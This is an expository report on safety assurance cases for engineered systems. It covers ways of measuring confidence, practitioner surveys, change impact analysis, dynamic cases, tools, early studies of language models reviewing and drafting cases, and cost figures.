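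Suppose a car that can see pedestrians at dusk has a 98 per cent chance of passing the daylight tests, and a car that can't has a 94 per cent chance. The weight of a pass is the difference between these chances divided by their sum, 0.04 / 1.92, or about 0.02. If the same two cars have a 95 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of passing the dusk tests, a pass at dusk has a weight of about 0.81. An engineer who considered only the first car's chances would think a daylight pass was slightly stronger evidence than a dusk pass.

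In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby don't want engineers to estimate these numbers. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough, because the benefit comes from having to consider that the claim might be false.

Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter about the reasoning between claims. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true as well. An argument that goes hazard by hazard therefore also needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete, with its own evidence. In the braking example, this was only an assumption, A1. If engineers can't close such a gap, they should state it so that the reviewer knows where to look. The team then answers each defeater much as Hawkins recommends, and should leave only doubts that it has examined and decided to accept.

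Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute suggested measuring progress by counting resolved defeaters. A team that has identified 20 defeaters and resolved 17 reports its confidence as "17 out of 20". This score is easy to understand and needs no probabilities, but if the team looks harder and finds five more defeaters, it falls to 17 out of 25, even though the team now understands the system better. The team could also raise its score from 17 out of 20 to 37 out of 40 by adding 20 trivial defeaters and dismissing them.

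*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) calls this "defeater hacking". An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), classified the doubts that come up in practice. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. The researchers read 46 papers, extracted 16 things a good record should contain, and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The person filling in the card names the claim in doubt, explains why the doubt matters, and records who raised it and with what expertise. The card also has space for the remedy, its limits and any remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and the form makes it obvious when an entry contains so little.

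One of their examples concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The remedy listed is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which helps with glare but not with calibration. A later reviewer could see this mismatch from the card without having met the person who wrote it.

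Nobody has yet tested the cards on an industrial case. The researchers filled in the two examples themselves, one for the drone and one for a DNA circuit, and leave user studies to future work. They admit that a team can fill in cards about minor problems and leave out the serious ones.

### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers want to calculate how much confidence a case deserves. Many of them use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The analyst enters probabilities for the variables at the bottom and a table or formula for each variable above them, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. For the braking case, she would have to estimate how likely the silent-running records are to be accurate. She would then estimate how likely unnecessary braking is to be rare if the records are accurate, and how likely if they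 are not.

Dempster–Shafer theory, the main alternative, separates disbelief from ignorance. Suppose a reviewer believes to degree 0.6 that a fault tree is complete. In ordinary probability, the remaining 0.4 must go to the possibility that it is incomplete. Under Dempster–Shafer, she can assign 0.1 to that possibility and 0.3 to not knowing. She then uses rules of combination to calculate the corresponding numbers for claims higher in the argument.

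Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, collected 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published calculations for ten of the proposals; the other two lacked a repeatable worked example. They then made small changes to the examples, keeping the original weights and rules where possible, and got implausible results from nine of the ten.

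One of the Dempster–Shafer proposals shows what went wrong. Its original example argued that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended this to 21 hazards and tried several variations. The last three columns show how far the method rated the support for the top claim as sufficient, insufficient or uncertain:

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
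|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The same, plus a very poor operating history | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Very poor evidence for that hazard, and 19 others recorded as a single hazard | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second and third versions the system has a serious problem, but the result hardly changes because good evidence about the other hazards hides the problem. A safety engineer would investigate a failed test first, but an analyst who trusted the 0.765 might not investigate it. Six of the 12 proposals allowed good evidence to hide bad or missing evidence.

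The last two rows describe the same system with the same evidence, but the case is acceptable under the method in only one of them. They differ only in whether an engineer listed 19 dangerous states as separate hazards or as one, which is largely a matter of taste.

A Bayesian proposal failed in another way. When Graydon and Holloway changed the probability that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Someone who was almost certain that the engineers had overlooked hazards would not be 86 per cent sure that the system was safe.

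The inventors of these methods had little evidence that the methods work. Most offered one example in which the method gave a sensible-looking answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, who judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results typically differed from a student's judgement by about one point, roughly as much as a student's own answers differed when the student was asked twice. But the team had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, so a reasonable fit was to be expected. Another team presented its method to 21 safety experts, after which 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and 8 were neutral.

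Graydon and Holloway accept that a method may be useful on average even if it fails in contrived cases, but they say only experiments or historical studies could show this. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar answers for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores go on to have fewer accidents. Until someone does this, they see no good reason to use the calculations in deciding whether to put a system into service. They also worry that people will trust a number more than an opinion, even when no more evidence supports it.

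A newer method avoids their counterexamples by relying on simple limits. If the top claim requires every hazard to be under control, it can't be more probable than the least probable claim below it. If there is only 5 per cent confidence that one hazard is under control, confidence in the top claim can't exceed 5 per cent, however good the rest of the evidence is. For the worst case, the analyst adds up the doubts, so 21 claims with 1 per cent doubt each leave at most 21 per cent doubt about the top claim. The arithmetic is much better, but the starting figures still depend on somebody's judgement. The method's inventors recommend using it alongside other kinds of review.

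### What practitioners use

The best evidence on practice comes from the 2024 interviews with 19 practitioners, all of whom had contributed to real assurance cases. The researchers asked each person a structured set of questions about how they come to trust a case. They then labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic, building up the list of topics as they went.

All 19 had had cases reviewed by other people. Twelve had looked for defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, so at least 11 of them had never used one on a real system. They could be prejudiced, but Graydon and Holloway tried the methods and reached much the same conclusion.

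The figure for review is less reassuring than it seems, because the word covers both a colleague's quick read and months of work by the kind of independent safety assessor the railways require. Review can also fail completely, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Because the interviews attracted specialists, 12 out of 19 is probably well above the share of all safety engineers who look for defeaters.

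One company in the study found about 25 previously unnoticed problems once it started to look for defeaters. It did not compare this with a second ordinary review, so it may have found them because of the method or just because it looked at the case again. Any fresh look at an old case will turn up something, as the two readers of the European airspace study found.

The interviewees gave several reasons for not using more of the published methods. The methods add work, and there is too little guidance on how to apply them. The results depend on personal judgement and are hard to interpret, and people doubted whether they could trust them.

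The extra work can be substantial. A case with 500 nodes might have 300 leaves at the bottom of the argument and 200 parents with something beneath them. A Dempster–Shafer method that needs four inputs for each leaf and three for each parent would require 1,200 + 600 = 1,800 judgements. A Bayesian method would need about 1,000. At two minutes per judgement, the first would take 60 hours and the second about 33, and two minutes is a short time to decide how far a test report supports a claim. Another of the proposals that Graydon and Holloway examined requires a separate argument of at least 51 boxes for every item of evidence. If all 300 leaves are evidence, the analyst would have to draw at least 15,300 boxes.

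Few of the proposals explain what the analyst should do with the resulting number. Without a threshold, a figure of 80 per cent could be far too little confidence to justify selling a car, or more than enough. Looking for defeaters also takes time and judgement, but it produces a list of specific problems that an engineer can act on.

### Language models as reviewers

If review is slow because experts are scarce, software might do some of it. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues pursued this idea before today's language models existed, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, arguing that manual review is laborious and depends on expensive expertise. Yu and colleagues have now tried it with the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

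The researchers turned Kelly's four stages into instructions and asked each model to list the problems in a case and suggest remedies. The models reviewed four published cases, and a fifth served as a worked example in some of the instructions. The researchers used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of them graded every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague.

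Detailed instructions helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average grade of 1.95 (lower is better) when it had step-by-step instructions and the worked example. For instance, it detected that the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers gave no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses. In the hardest and most important of the four stages, criticising the argument, the same set-up produced very clear objections, but many of them were not much help. Its reviews at that stage scored 1.1 for how informative they were and only 3.0 for how useful.

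All the models sometimes produced fabricated content. Two claims in the pump case had the same label, G3, and Gemini's output listed both as unsupported, although one had support. The models also missed some duplicate labels, which a few lines of ordinary code would always find. When Yu and colleagues asked the models for an overall mark for each case, every model's average mark was middling, but the models agreed on individual cases only about as often as expected by chance.

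These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models would do. The cases also came from academic papers and had between 24 and 76 elements each, so the experiment didn't test full industrial cases. The models saw the argument but not the documents it cited, and they often objected that a document was missing or unclear when a real reviewer would have opened it. Because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these cases, the grades can't show how many the models missed.

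Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the reviews that language models write, and warn that this checking could raise the cost of a case. Graydon and Lehman examined the research on language models and assurance cases for NASA in 2025 and concluded that it was too early to say whether the models can do this kind of work.

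## What happens to the case when the system changes?

An assessor accepts a case for one version of a system, used in one way. Later a supplier discontinues a part, a programmer fixes a bug, or the operator decides to run the plant for another ten years. Experience in service may also contradict a prediction in the case. Change impact analysis means finding out which claims and evidence a change may have invalidated.

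Standards require the case to be updated when the system changes but give little guidance on how to do it. Britain's 1994 railway regulations required operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate". In defence, ASEMS's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires project teams to maintain "through-life safety cases". IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, is more specific and requires anyone who changes the software to determine which modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities to repeat. ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, require an impact analysis and then an update of the case. UL 4600 also requires this when the intended operating environment changes.

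Cârlan, Gallina and Soima conclude in *Safety Case Maintenance* that no standard in any sector offers guidance on concrete techniques. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) report in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* that some standards don't even make clear when a change impact analysis is due.

### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a procedure that they developed after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers' difficulties began with noticing that a change mattered at all, since a small change in how people use a system can look harmless. The indirect effects were hard to follow through a long text, and often nobody had written down the assumptions. The procedure uses a GSN diagram and has five steps, three to assess the damage and two to repair it:

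1. Recognise the challenge. Someone notices that a change affects a requirement, an item of evidence or the context of the argument.
2. Mark it on the diagram, with a cross through each element that the change directly challenges.
3. Trace the effect along the lines of the diagram.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Carry out the repair from the top down, restating claims where necessary until they connect to valid evidence again.

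In step 3, doubt about an item of evidence spreads up to the claim it supports and then to the claims above. Doubt about context also spreads down, because everything below a claim inherits its context. Kelly and McDermid call this tracing "pessimistic" because it finds everything that the change could have affected. An engineer then has to judge which of those elements the change actually damaged.

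Suppose the supplier of the camera in the emergency braking example stops making it, and the replacement has a wider lens and a sharper image. The design specification, C1, is now wrong. It is context for the top claim, so the tracing rules cast doubt on all 11 elements of the case. The engineers go through them and reach these verdicts:

| Element | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1, design specification | Revise | It describes the old camera |
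| S1, argument over each hazard | Still valid | It does not depend on the type of camera |
| C2, hazard log, and A1, its completeness | Still valid | The engineers look for new hazards and find none |
| Sn1, silent-running records | Invalid | The software was reacting to the old camera's images |
| Sn2, false-signal tests | Partly invalid | The radar tests stand, but the camera tests do not |
| Sn3, track tests | Invalid | Nobody knows how well the new camera detects the dummies |
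| Sn4, fault tree for lost brake commands | Still valid | The camera plays no part in carrying the commands |
| G2 and G3, claims about the two hazards | Unsupported | They have lost evidence |
| G1, top claim | Unsupported | It depends on G2 and G3 |

The change has damaged seven elements and left four intact. The judgment that the fault tree is intact could easily be wrong. If the new camera sends more data over the network that also carries brake commands, a command might arrive late, and the fault tree would need another branch. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision so that somebody else can check it.

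The manufacturer can repair the argument by weakening a claim, restricting the conditions of use or finding new evidence. For example, it might limit the function to 50 km/h or repeat the tests. Suppose it repeats the track tests first, then finds during silent running that the sharper image makes the car brake for more shadows. The engineers make the detector less sensitive, which casts doubt on the track tests they have just finished. The procedure requires them to trace the effects of each repair as they did those of the original change, so one new camera can require several rounds of repair.

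Engineers can make a case easier to repair by supporting a claim with two kinds of evidence that the same change is unlikely to undermine. Kelly and McDermid's example is a system that must respond within five seconds when a nuclear reactor needs to shut down. The slowest response is 2.7 seconds according to an analysis of the code, and 2.4 seconds in timed tests. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the five-second claim with plenty of margin, and if a corrected analysis gives 2.9 seconds, only the claim about the analysis needs a new number. In the braking case, G2 also rests on two kinds of evidence, but both involved the old camera, so one change damaged both.

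A GSN diagram doesn't show every dependency. A fault tree may use failure rates from a separate analysis of components, with no line between the two on the diagram. If someone revises the failure rates, an engineer who follows only the diagram won't know that the fault tree is out of date.

### What the survey found

The survey by de la Vara and colleagues is the broadest evidence of what engineers do. Between November 2013 and January 2014, the researchers questioned people who had taken part in change impact analysis for safety evidence, recruiting them mainly through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts. They kept 97 of the 129 responses. The respondents came from 16 fields, most often aerospace, and had worked in 28 countries under 47 safety standards. All of them had done this kind of analysis, so the survey can't show how many projects skip it.

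Respondents analysed changes more often during development than after the system entered service. Of the 84 people who answered this part, 51 per cent had analysed changes to a new system during development in most or all of their projects. Only 23 per cent had analysed changes during maintenance that often, and 24 per cent had never analysed a maintenance change, though some of them may have worked only on new systems.

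Respondents were also asked about 14 kinds of document and other material. They said how often a change to each had led to an impact analysis, and how often each had itself been affected by a change elsewhere. The table compares safety cases with requirements specifications:

| | Never | Few projects | Some projects | Most projects | Every project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to safety case led to an analysis | 10% | 22% | 27% | 14% | 26% |
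| Change elsewhere affected safety case | 7% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| Change to requirements led to an analysis | 4% | 9% | 26% | 23% | 38% |
| Change elsewhere affected requirements | 5% | 18% | 32% | 16% | 29% |

De la Vara and colleagues were worried that 29 per cent of respondents had seen their safety cases affected in few projects or none. They also found no strong correlation between how often changes to other documents led to an analysis and how often the safety case was affected. This could be harmless, since a new test report may leave the claim it supports intact, and teams may finish their changes before they write the case. But teams may also be failing to update the case, and the researchers conclude that many practitioners might not be adequately managing how their cases evolve.

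The percentages only modestly support that conclusion, because changes reached safety cases about as often as they reached requirements. The lack of correlation is more worrying. It is also little comfort if teams write the case after the changes have stopped, because the methods warn against assembling it so late.

When a change began in the safety case, 41 of 73 respondents (56 per cent) worked out its effects entirely by hand, by reading documents and asking colleagues. Only two had a tool that did most or all of the work. The share working entirely by hand was 32 per cent for changes to source code and highest, at 68 per cent, for changes to assumptions and operating conditions. De la Vara and colleagues find the 68 per cent figure alarming, because poor handling of such a change led to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

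Ninety people rated how often they faced 13 difficulties. Half lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects. The next most common difficulties were estimating the effort a change would take (47 per cent), the number of items to trace (41 per cent), and links between items that were too coarse (38 per cent) or missing (37 per cent). The purpose of the work is to determine how a change affects safety, and a third had trouble doing that.

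Neither experience nor automation helped much, as both correlated only weakly with how often these difficulties occurred. Of the 76 people who answered a question about improvements, 67 per cent wanted better information, such as traceability, guidance or training, and 36 per cent wanted better tools. The preference for information makes sense, because software can only follow links that someone has recorded.

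### Filling in the form

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) describes change impact analysis at a company that makes industrial control systems. Its product has more than a million lines of code and dates from the 1980s. Before submitting a code change, a developer fills in a form with 12 questions. These forms are an important part of the safety case that the company presents to an outside assessor. Borg interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India, ten of whom were developers.

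The researchers estimate that a developer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on these analyses, or one a week at one or two hours each. This is a rough figure. Seven of the 12 people who gave an average time per analysis said four hours or more, while one senior engineer thought a typical developer did only about 20 analyses a year for bug fixes. Developers also found it hard to separate the analysis from the rest of the work on a bug.

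Interviewees mentioned motivation more often than any other general difficulty. One said that for some issues the analysis was "just worthless stuff, done for the process", while another called it "very fundamental". Senior engineers tended to value it more, and some remembered fixes that had introduced new bugs. One interviewee had seen newcomers fill in the form just to move an issue along. Another had no way of knowing whether his answers were right: "I am the judge." A junior developer suggested having someone review the forms before submission, as the company already did with code.

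Engineers had less trouble finding the affected code than the affected requirements, documents and tests. The form's 12 questions cover all of these, but not which claim in the safety case the change affects. A developer could therefore answer every question correctly without updating the safety argument. Someone else may identify the affected claims later, but by then the developer who understood the change may have moved on to other work.

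### Why false alarms matter

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which described 26 approaches to automating the tracing. Only two were in commercial tools, NOR-STA and ASCE. Fifteen of the 26 identify the elements that a change directly challenges but don't trace the effect through the rest of the argument. None of them handles a change to an assumption about the setting, so an engineer has to manually check everything that depends on that assumption. The survey found the least automation for this kind of change.

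Cârlan and colleagues list 17 of the 26 as prone to false alarms, meaning they flag elements that are still valid. Most of the others handle narrow kinds of change or regenerate parts of the case from templates.

False alarms are a nuisance in a small case and can make a tool useless in a large one. In the earlier imaginary case with 100 hazards and 305 boxes, if the design specification applies to the whole argument, changing it puts all 305 boxes in doubt. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 51 hours. Suppose the change has damaged 15 of them. An engineer who marks every box "no impact" without reading it will be right 95 per cent of the time but will miss all 15 damaged boxes. After a few such changes, she has good reason to expect the next flag to be false too. This is a plausible prediction about how engineers would behave, but Cârlan and colleagues compared methods and did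 not observe engineers using them.

Flagging fewer elements can mean missing real damage. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, try to avoid this by using more precise information about the system. Their method sorts elements into those to revise, recheck or reuse. One refinement links individual names within a claim to parts of the system. In their example, a claim about a car's sliding door mentions a speed controller and a backup switch. If only the switch changes, the engineer has to revise only the part of the claim that mentions it.

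*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes a simpler method, in which each item of evidence lists the versions of the documents and designs behind it. Software could then flag the silent-running records as soon as the camera's version number changed. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested this when they published the paper.

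Language models may narrow the search further. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes a method using GPT-4o that found 85.7 per cent of the requirements affected by a change, with engineers inspecting only 3.0 per cent of all requirements. With extra information about the field, the figures were 95.8 and 3.4 per cent. Newer models may do better. The experiments did not cover safety arguments, where the few items the method misses could be the ones that matter most.

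Tools can also rerun the tests and analyses that a change has made outdated. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes trying this on an automated valet parking system with the car supplier DENSO. When a requirement changes, the software marks the claims it affects directly and indirectly, then reruns only the relevant tools. The researchers describe their experience as preliminary, and they built only fragments of the full argument.

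### Dynamic assurance cases

A dynamic assurance case is connected to data from the system in operation, so engineers can see whether the case's claims still hold. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* set out the idea in 2015, using an example from aviation. Some practitioners want something similar. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 6 of the 19 people interviewed gave a "live" model of assurance as a reason for writing a case.

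*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) shows how engineers could keep the case up to date for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A camera on the wing feeds a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Monitors check for unfamiliar images and predict the chance that the aircraft will stray too far. The results colour the claims in the argument green, orange or red. Between flights, engineers compare what happened with the failure rates assumed in the case.

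If the case assumes m events in N missions, the assumed rate is p = m/N, and the next k missions should produce about k × p events. For example, if the braking case assumes 10 unnecessary brakings per million trips, the next 200,000 trips should produce about two. If there are two or fewer, the engineers keep the assumption. If there are five, they raise the estimate to 15 in 1.2 million trips, or 12.5 per million, and recalculate the overall risk. If the risk is still below the target, they can improve the system or accept the increase, but if it exceeds the target, they should stop operation and reconsider the design.

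With such small numbers, chance matters a lot. If the true rate is exactly 10 per million and the events are independent, there is still about a 32 per cent chance of three or more events in 200,000 trips. The rule would then raise the estimate even though the true rate had not risen. This errs on the side of caution, but engineers could spend a lot of time investigating increases caused by chance.

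Denney and colleagues also describe the traditional objection to frequent updates, that an argument which needs changing after the system enters service was already invalid. This objection is too strict for a case that openly relies on predictions, but if a team keeps rewriting its claims to fit bad results, better monitoring won't solve the problem.

There is still little evidence of dynamic cases in operation. Denney and colleagues connected their measurements to simulations and listed the process for updating the case as a next step. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking a case to the software operators use to supervise remote vehicles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) demonstrates a method in which confidence grows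 while a system stays within its limits and drops promptly when it doesn't. Herd and Heinemann tested it in simulation, on a driving function that detects construction cones. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, states that practical applications "remain scarce".

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles to keeping a case up to date: too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. These obstacles matter more for systems that change often, as AI models do. The methods that update a case during operation also cover only a few kinds of change. Those that Cârlan and colleagues reviewed respond to new values of certain system settings, but not to a new hazard or requirement.

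Engineers also lack agreed rules for deciding how much of a case to reopen. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) suggests that a new component may need only a local check if it still meets the conditions that the rest of the system relies on. If the division of work between components changes, several claims may fail at once. The paper leaves the rules for telling these situations apart to future research.

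## Which tools are used, and what does a case cost?

Researchers and companies have built dozens of programs for writing, checking and updating assurance cases. Engineers use some of them, but also do a lot of the work in Word, Excel and in-house software. Studies of practice report many opinions about how much effort a case takes, but very few measurements.

### The tools that exist

The survey *Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools* (Maksimov, Fung and colleagues, 2018) lists 37 tools, according to *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of research on security cases. That review found 16 tools in its own field, seven of them built by the researchers who wrote about them. A tool that only its inventors have described may have no other users.

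The simplest tools only draw the diagram, which for the emergency braking case means 11 boxes and the lines between them. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes more advanced tools that also link parts of the case to one another, handle several notations and check the content. Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik (2020) compared ten tools that help people assess a case. Some use type checking, which confirms that each element contains the right kind of content. Others calculate confidence with Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, so they have the problems that Graydon and Holloway found in those methods.

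The total of 37 doesn't show how many tools still work. D-Case Editor, a free program for drawing GSN diagrams, last changed in 2015, according to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024). The original version of the Evidential Tool Bus last changed in 2016, but other researchers adopted the idea and later tried it on the valet parking system.

A better guide to what is available is the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Tools*, a web page last updated in May 2025. It lists eight tools that support GSN:

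| Tool | What it offers | Status given on the page |
|---|---|---|
| AdvoCATE | Arguments combined with hazard analysis and requirements | Available on request from NASA |
| ASCE | Creation and management of cases in several notations | Commercial; version 5.1 came out in 2022 |
| Astah System Safety | System models that convert into GSN elements | Current, but the maker is dropping its separate GSN tool |
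| D-Case Editor | GSN drawing with a library of patterns | Apparently no updates since 2011 |
| gsn2x | Diagrams generated from a text file | Open source |
| NOR-STA | Shared online editing, version history, links to evidence | Version 7.9 came out in 2022 |
| SafeTbox | GSN inside the modelling program Enterprise Architect | Free for academic use; commercial licences available |
| Socrates | Shared online editing, with support for defeaters | Active in December 2022 |

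The list is incomplete, and most of the descriptions come from the tools' makers. The page's date for D-Case Editor differs by four years from the one above, but D-Case Editor is a poor choice for a new project whichever date is correct.

### What engineers report using

The survey of change impact analysis by de la Vara and colleagues has the most detail on everyday software. The 84 people who answered its questions about tools named 98 tools between them. Excel and Word were common, and in-house programs were the most frequent choice for nine of the 14 kinds of document and other material in the survey. The only commercial products named for more than half of the 14 were DOORS, a requirements database, and VeroTrace, which a single respondent used. Some respondents also named ASCE, which the researchers had seen in the literature before the survey without finding evidence that anyone used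 it for change impact analysis.

These answers date from 2013 and 2014. They concern the analysis of changes, so they don't show which tools people used to write the argument. The total of 98 also includes programming tools for source code. Still, it suggests that a new assurance-case tool has to work with a different set of software at almost every company.

Three of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed had made and managed cases with in-house tools. Six thought better software was worth looking for, mainly to cope with large cases and with changes. The two federal assessors said that cases made with tools were usually easier to review. Cheng and colleagues name two commercial products, ASCE and TurboAC, but conclude that current tools either handle large cases badly or serve a narrow field.

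In the 2020 survey of 31 people about requirements work, 16 mainly used GSN, five structured text and three plain text (Almendra, 2023, *On the Integration of Requirements Engineering and Assurance Case Development*). The 16 GSN users may not all have had a specialist tool, since any program that draws boxes and arrows can produce GSN.

Almendra also asked respondents whether they had any automation for creating or maintaining arguments and reports. Only eight of the 31 answered, and two of those said they had none. Four used the reporting features of their existing tools, one used a tracing tool to check that the case covered the requirements, and one only named products from SAP and Oracle. The share with some automation was 19 per cent if the other 23 had none, and 94 per cent if they all had some but didn't describe it. The lower figure seems much more likely, but the survey responses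 aren't enough to confirm it.

Engineers who use diagrams often work with narrative reports too, so they also need a word processor. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 11 of the 19 interviewees had experience with both structured notation and narrative reports, and only six had used structured notation alone.

### Why specialist tools are slow to spread

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program checks critical software independently of its developers, and about 70 of its staff worked on the Artemis Moon missions. They kept their assurance claims in Jira, a program for tracking bugs and tasks, according to *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* by Whitman, Black and colleagues. Each claim was a ticket, and tickets for detailed claims sat under tickets for broader ones.

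Using Jira was convenient because the analysts already managed their work in it. But they ended up with hundreds of tickets, and four teams organised their claims differently. The analysts found it hard to see how the claims fitted together or what they implied about a whole mission. In June 2019, 12 analysts met for three days to design a new process. The group that followed up their plan chose GSN and Enterprise Architect, a general modelling program.

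The team had to adapt the new software, Enterprise Architect, to GSN and train analysts who had never written an assurance case. The program was intimidating at first, but a pilot group soon learned the basics. The team kept Jira for tasks and used an in-house program for risk scores and two other databases for defects and project risks. Whitman and colleagues wanted to connect these systems so that staff would spend less effort moving data. They still considered tooling a major obstacle and hoped eventually to build their own program.

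Links to existing data are a problem elsewhere too. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, trace the problem to the early use of notations such as GSN in paper documents, which refer to other documents by name. In the braking case, a reader can find the right report from the circle marked "Track test results", but a computer can't determine from it which version of the braking software the report covers. Wei and colleagues built a prototype that stores such links and checks them automatically, and demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle. Because they are presenting their own tool, they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones, and the makers of NOR-STA and SafeTbox already advertise links to evidence. Somebody at the company still has to set up those links and keep them correct.

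Training adds to the cost. One person interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* said that standard engineering courses don't usually cover assurance cases. A new employee may therefore have to learn the method and the software together. Another interviewee complained that structured notations add unnecessary detail, since an argument needs only premises and reasoning.

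In some industries an engineer also needs a qualified tool, one that has passed checks showing that its output is reliable. Individual respondents to the survey by de la Vara and colleagues called for qualified tools and for results they could submit as evidence. One said that people always assess the effects of a change by hand, whatever tools they have. Qualification matters much more for a tool that decides which tests are still valid than for one that only draws diagrams, because a reviewer can see whether a diagram is right, while an engineer who has to repeat the tool's work on the tests saves no time.

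The tool may also be discontinued. Aircraft and signalling systems can stay in service for decades, so a safety manager may reasonably prefer a Word document, even a clumsy one, to a better-designed file that may become unreadable in that time.

Many of the complaints come from people developing an alternative, so it is hard to say which of these obstacles matters most. *Trusta* (2023), for instance, calls current tools immature and introduces a new one. Its main criticism is fair, though. Claims are written in ordinary language, so software can't easily show that the lower claims together establish the one above. Nair and colleagues found that researchers had put significant effort into techniques that industry seldom adopted, and that industry would benefit from more tool support. Both findings can be true if researchers have been building tools that don't meet industry's needs.

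### Drafts by language models

A language model can produce a plausible assurance case in minutes. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) describes an early test. The researchers first asked GPT-4 about the rules of GSN and had it produce individual elements. They then had it generate 32 safety cases and compared them with two existing ones.

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) compared safety cases drafted by GPT-4 with three reference cases, including one for a system that manages a car's position in its lane. Two of the measures compared wording and another compared meaning. The drafts were also assessed separately for whether they were reasonable. Sivakumar reports moderate accuracy and high similarity in meaning, but warns that GPT-4 can invent content and give a different answer each time.

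Similarity to a reference case is a weak test of a draft safety argument. If the reference case for the braking function contains the claim "The car stops for pedestrians at dusk" and the draft has "The car stops for pedestrians in daylight" instead, the sentences are nearly identical, but the draft has lost the harder claim. A draft that covers nine hazards out of ten will also closely resemble the reference. An engineer would want to know how many hazards the draft missed and how many of its claims were false, and similarity scores measure neither. Including a good argument that the human author overlooked can also lower a draft's score.

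GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would write. A stronger model would still need the hazard log, the design documents and the test records. It could propose track tests as evidence from a description of the braking function alone, but it couldn't determine from that description whether anyone had carried them out.

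A generated draft may also let a team skip the hard thinking that writing an argument requires. The team still has to review the draft, and Yu and colleagues found that people also needed to check the models' reviews. A useful trial would give two teams the same system, let only one start from a generated draft, and compare the hours they spent and the flaws left in their arguments.

### What the cost figures count

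Four figures from published accounts show how much depends on what people count:

| Figure | Project | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 person-years | Darlington nuclear plant, reported in 1998 | Assessing the protection system's software | Writing the software |
| 50 to 100 hours per developer per year | Maker of industrial control systems, reported in 2016 | Change impact analyses | The outside assessor's time |
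| About two years | SMIRK, a research project, reported in 2024 | Duration of the whole project | Number of staff and their hours |
| 36 analyst-days | NASA's Artemis software assurance, June 2019 | The three-day workshop, at 12 analysts a day | Facilitators, software, training and writing the case |

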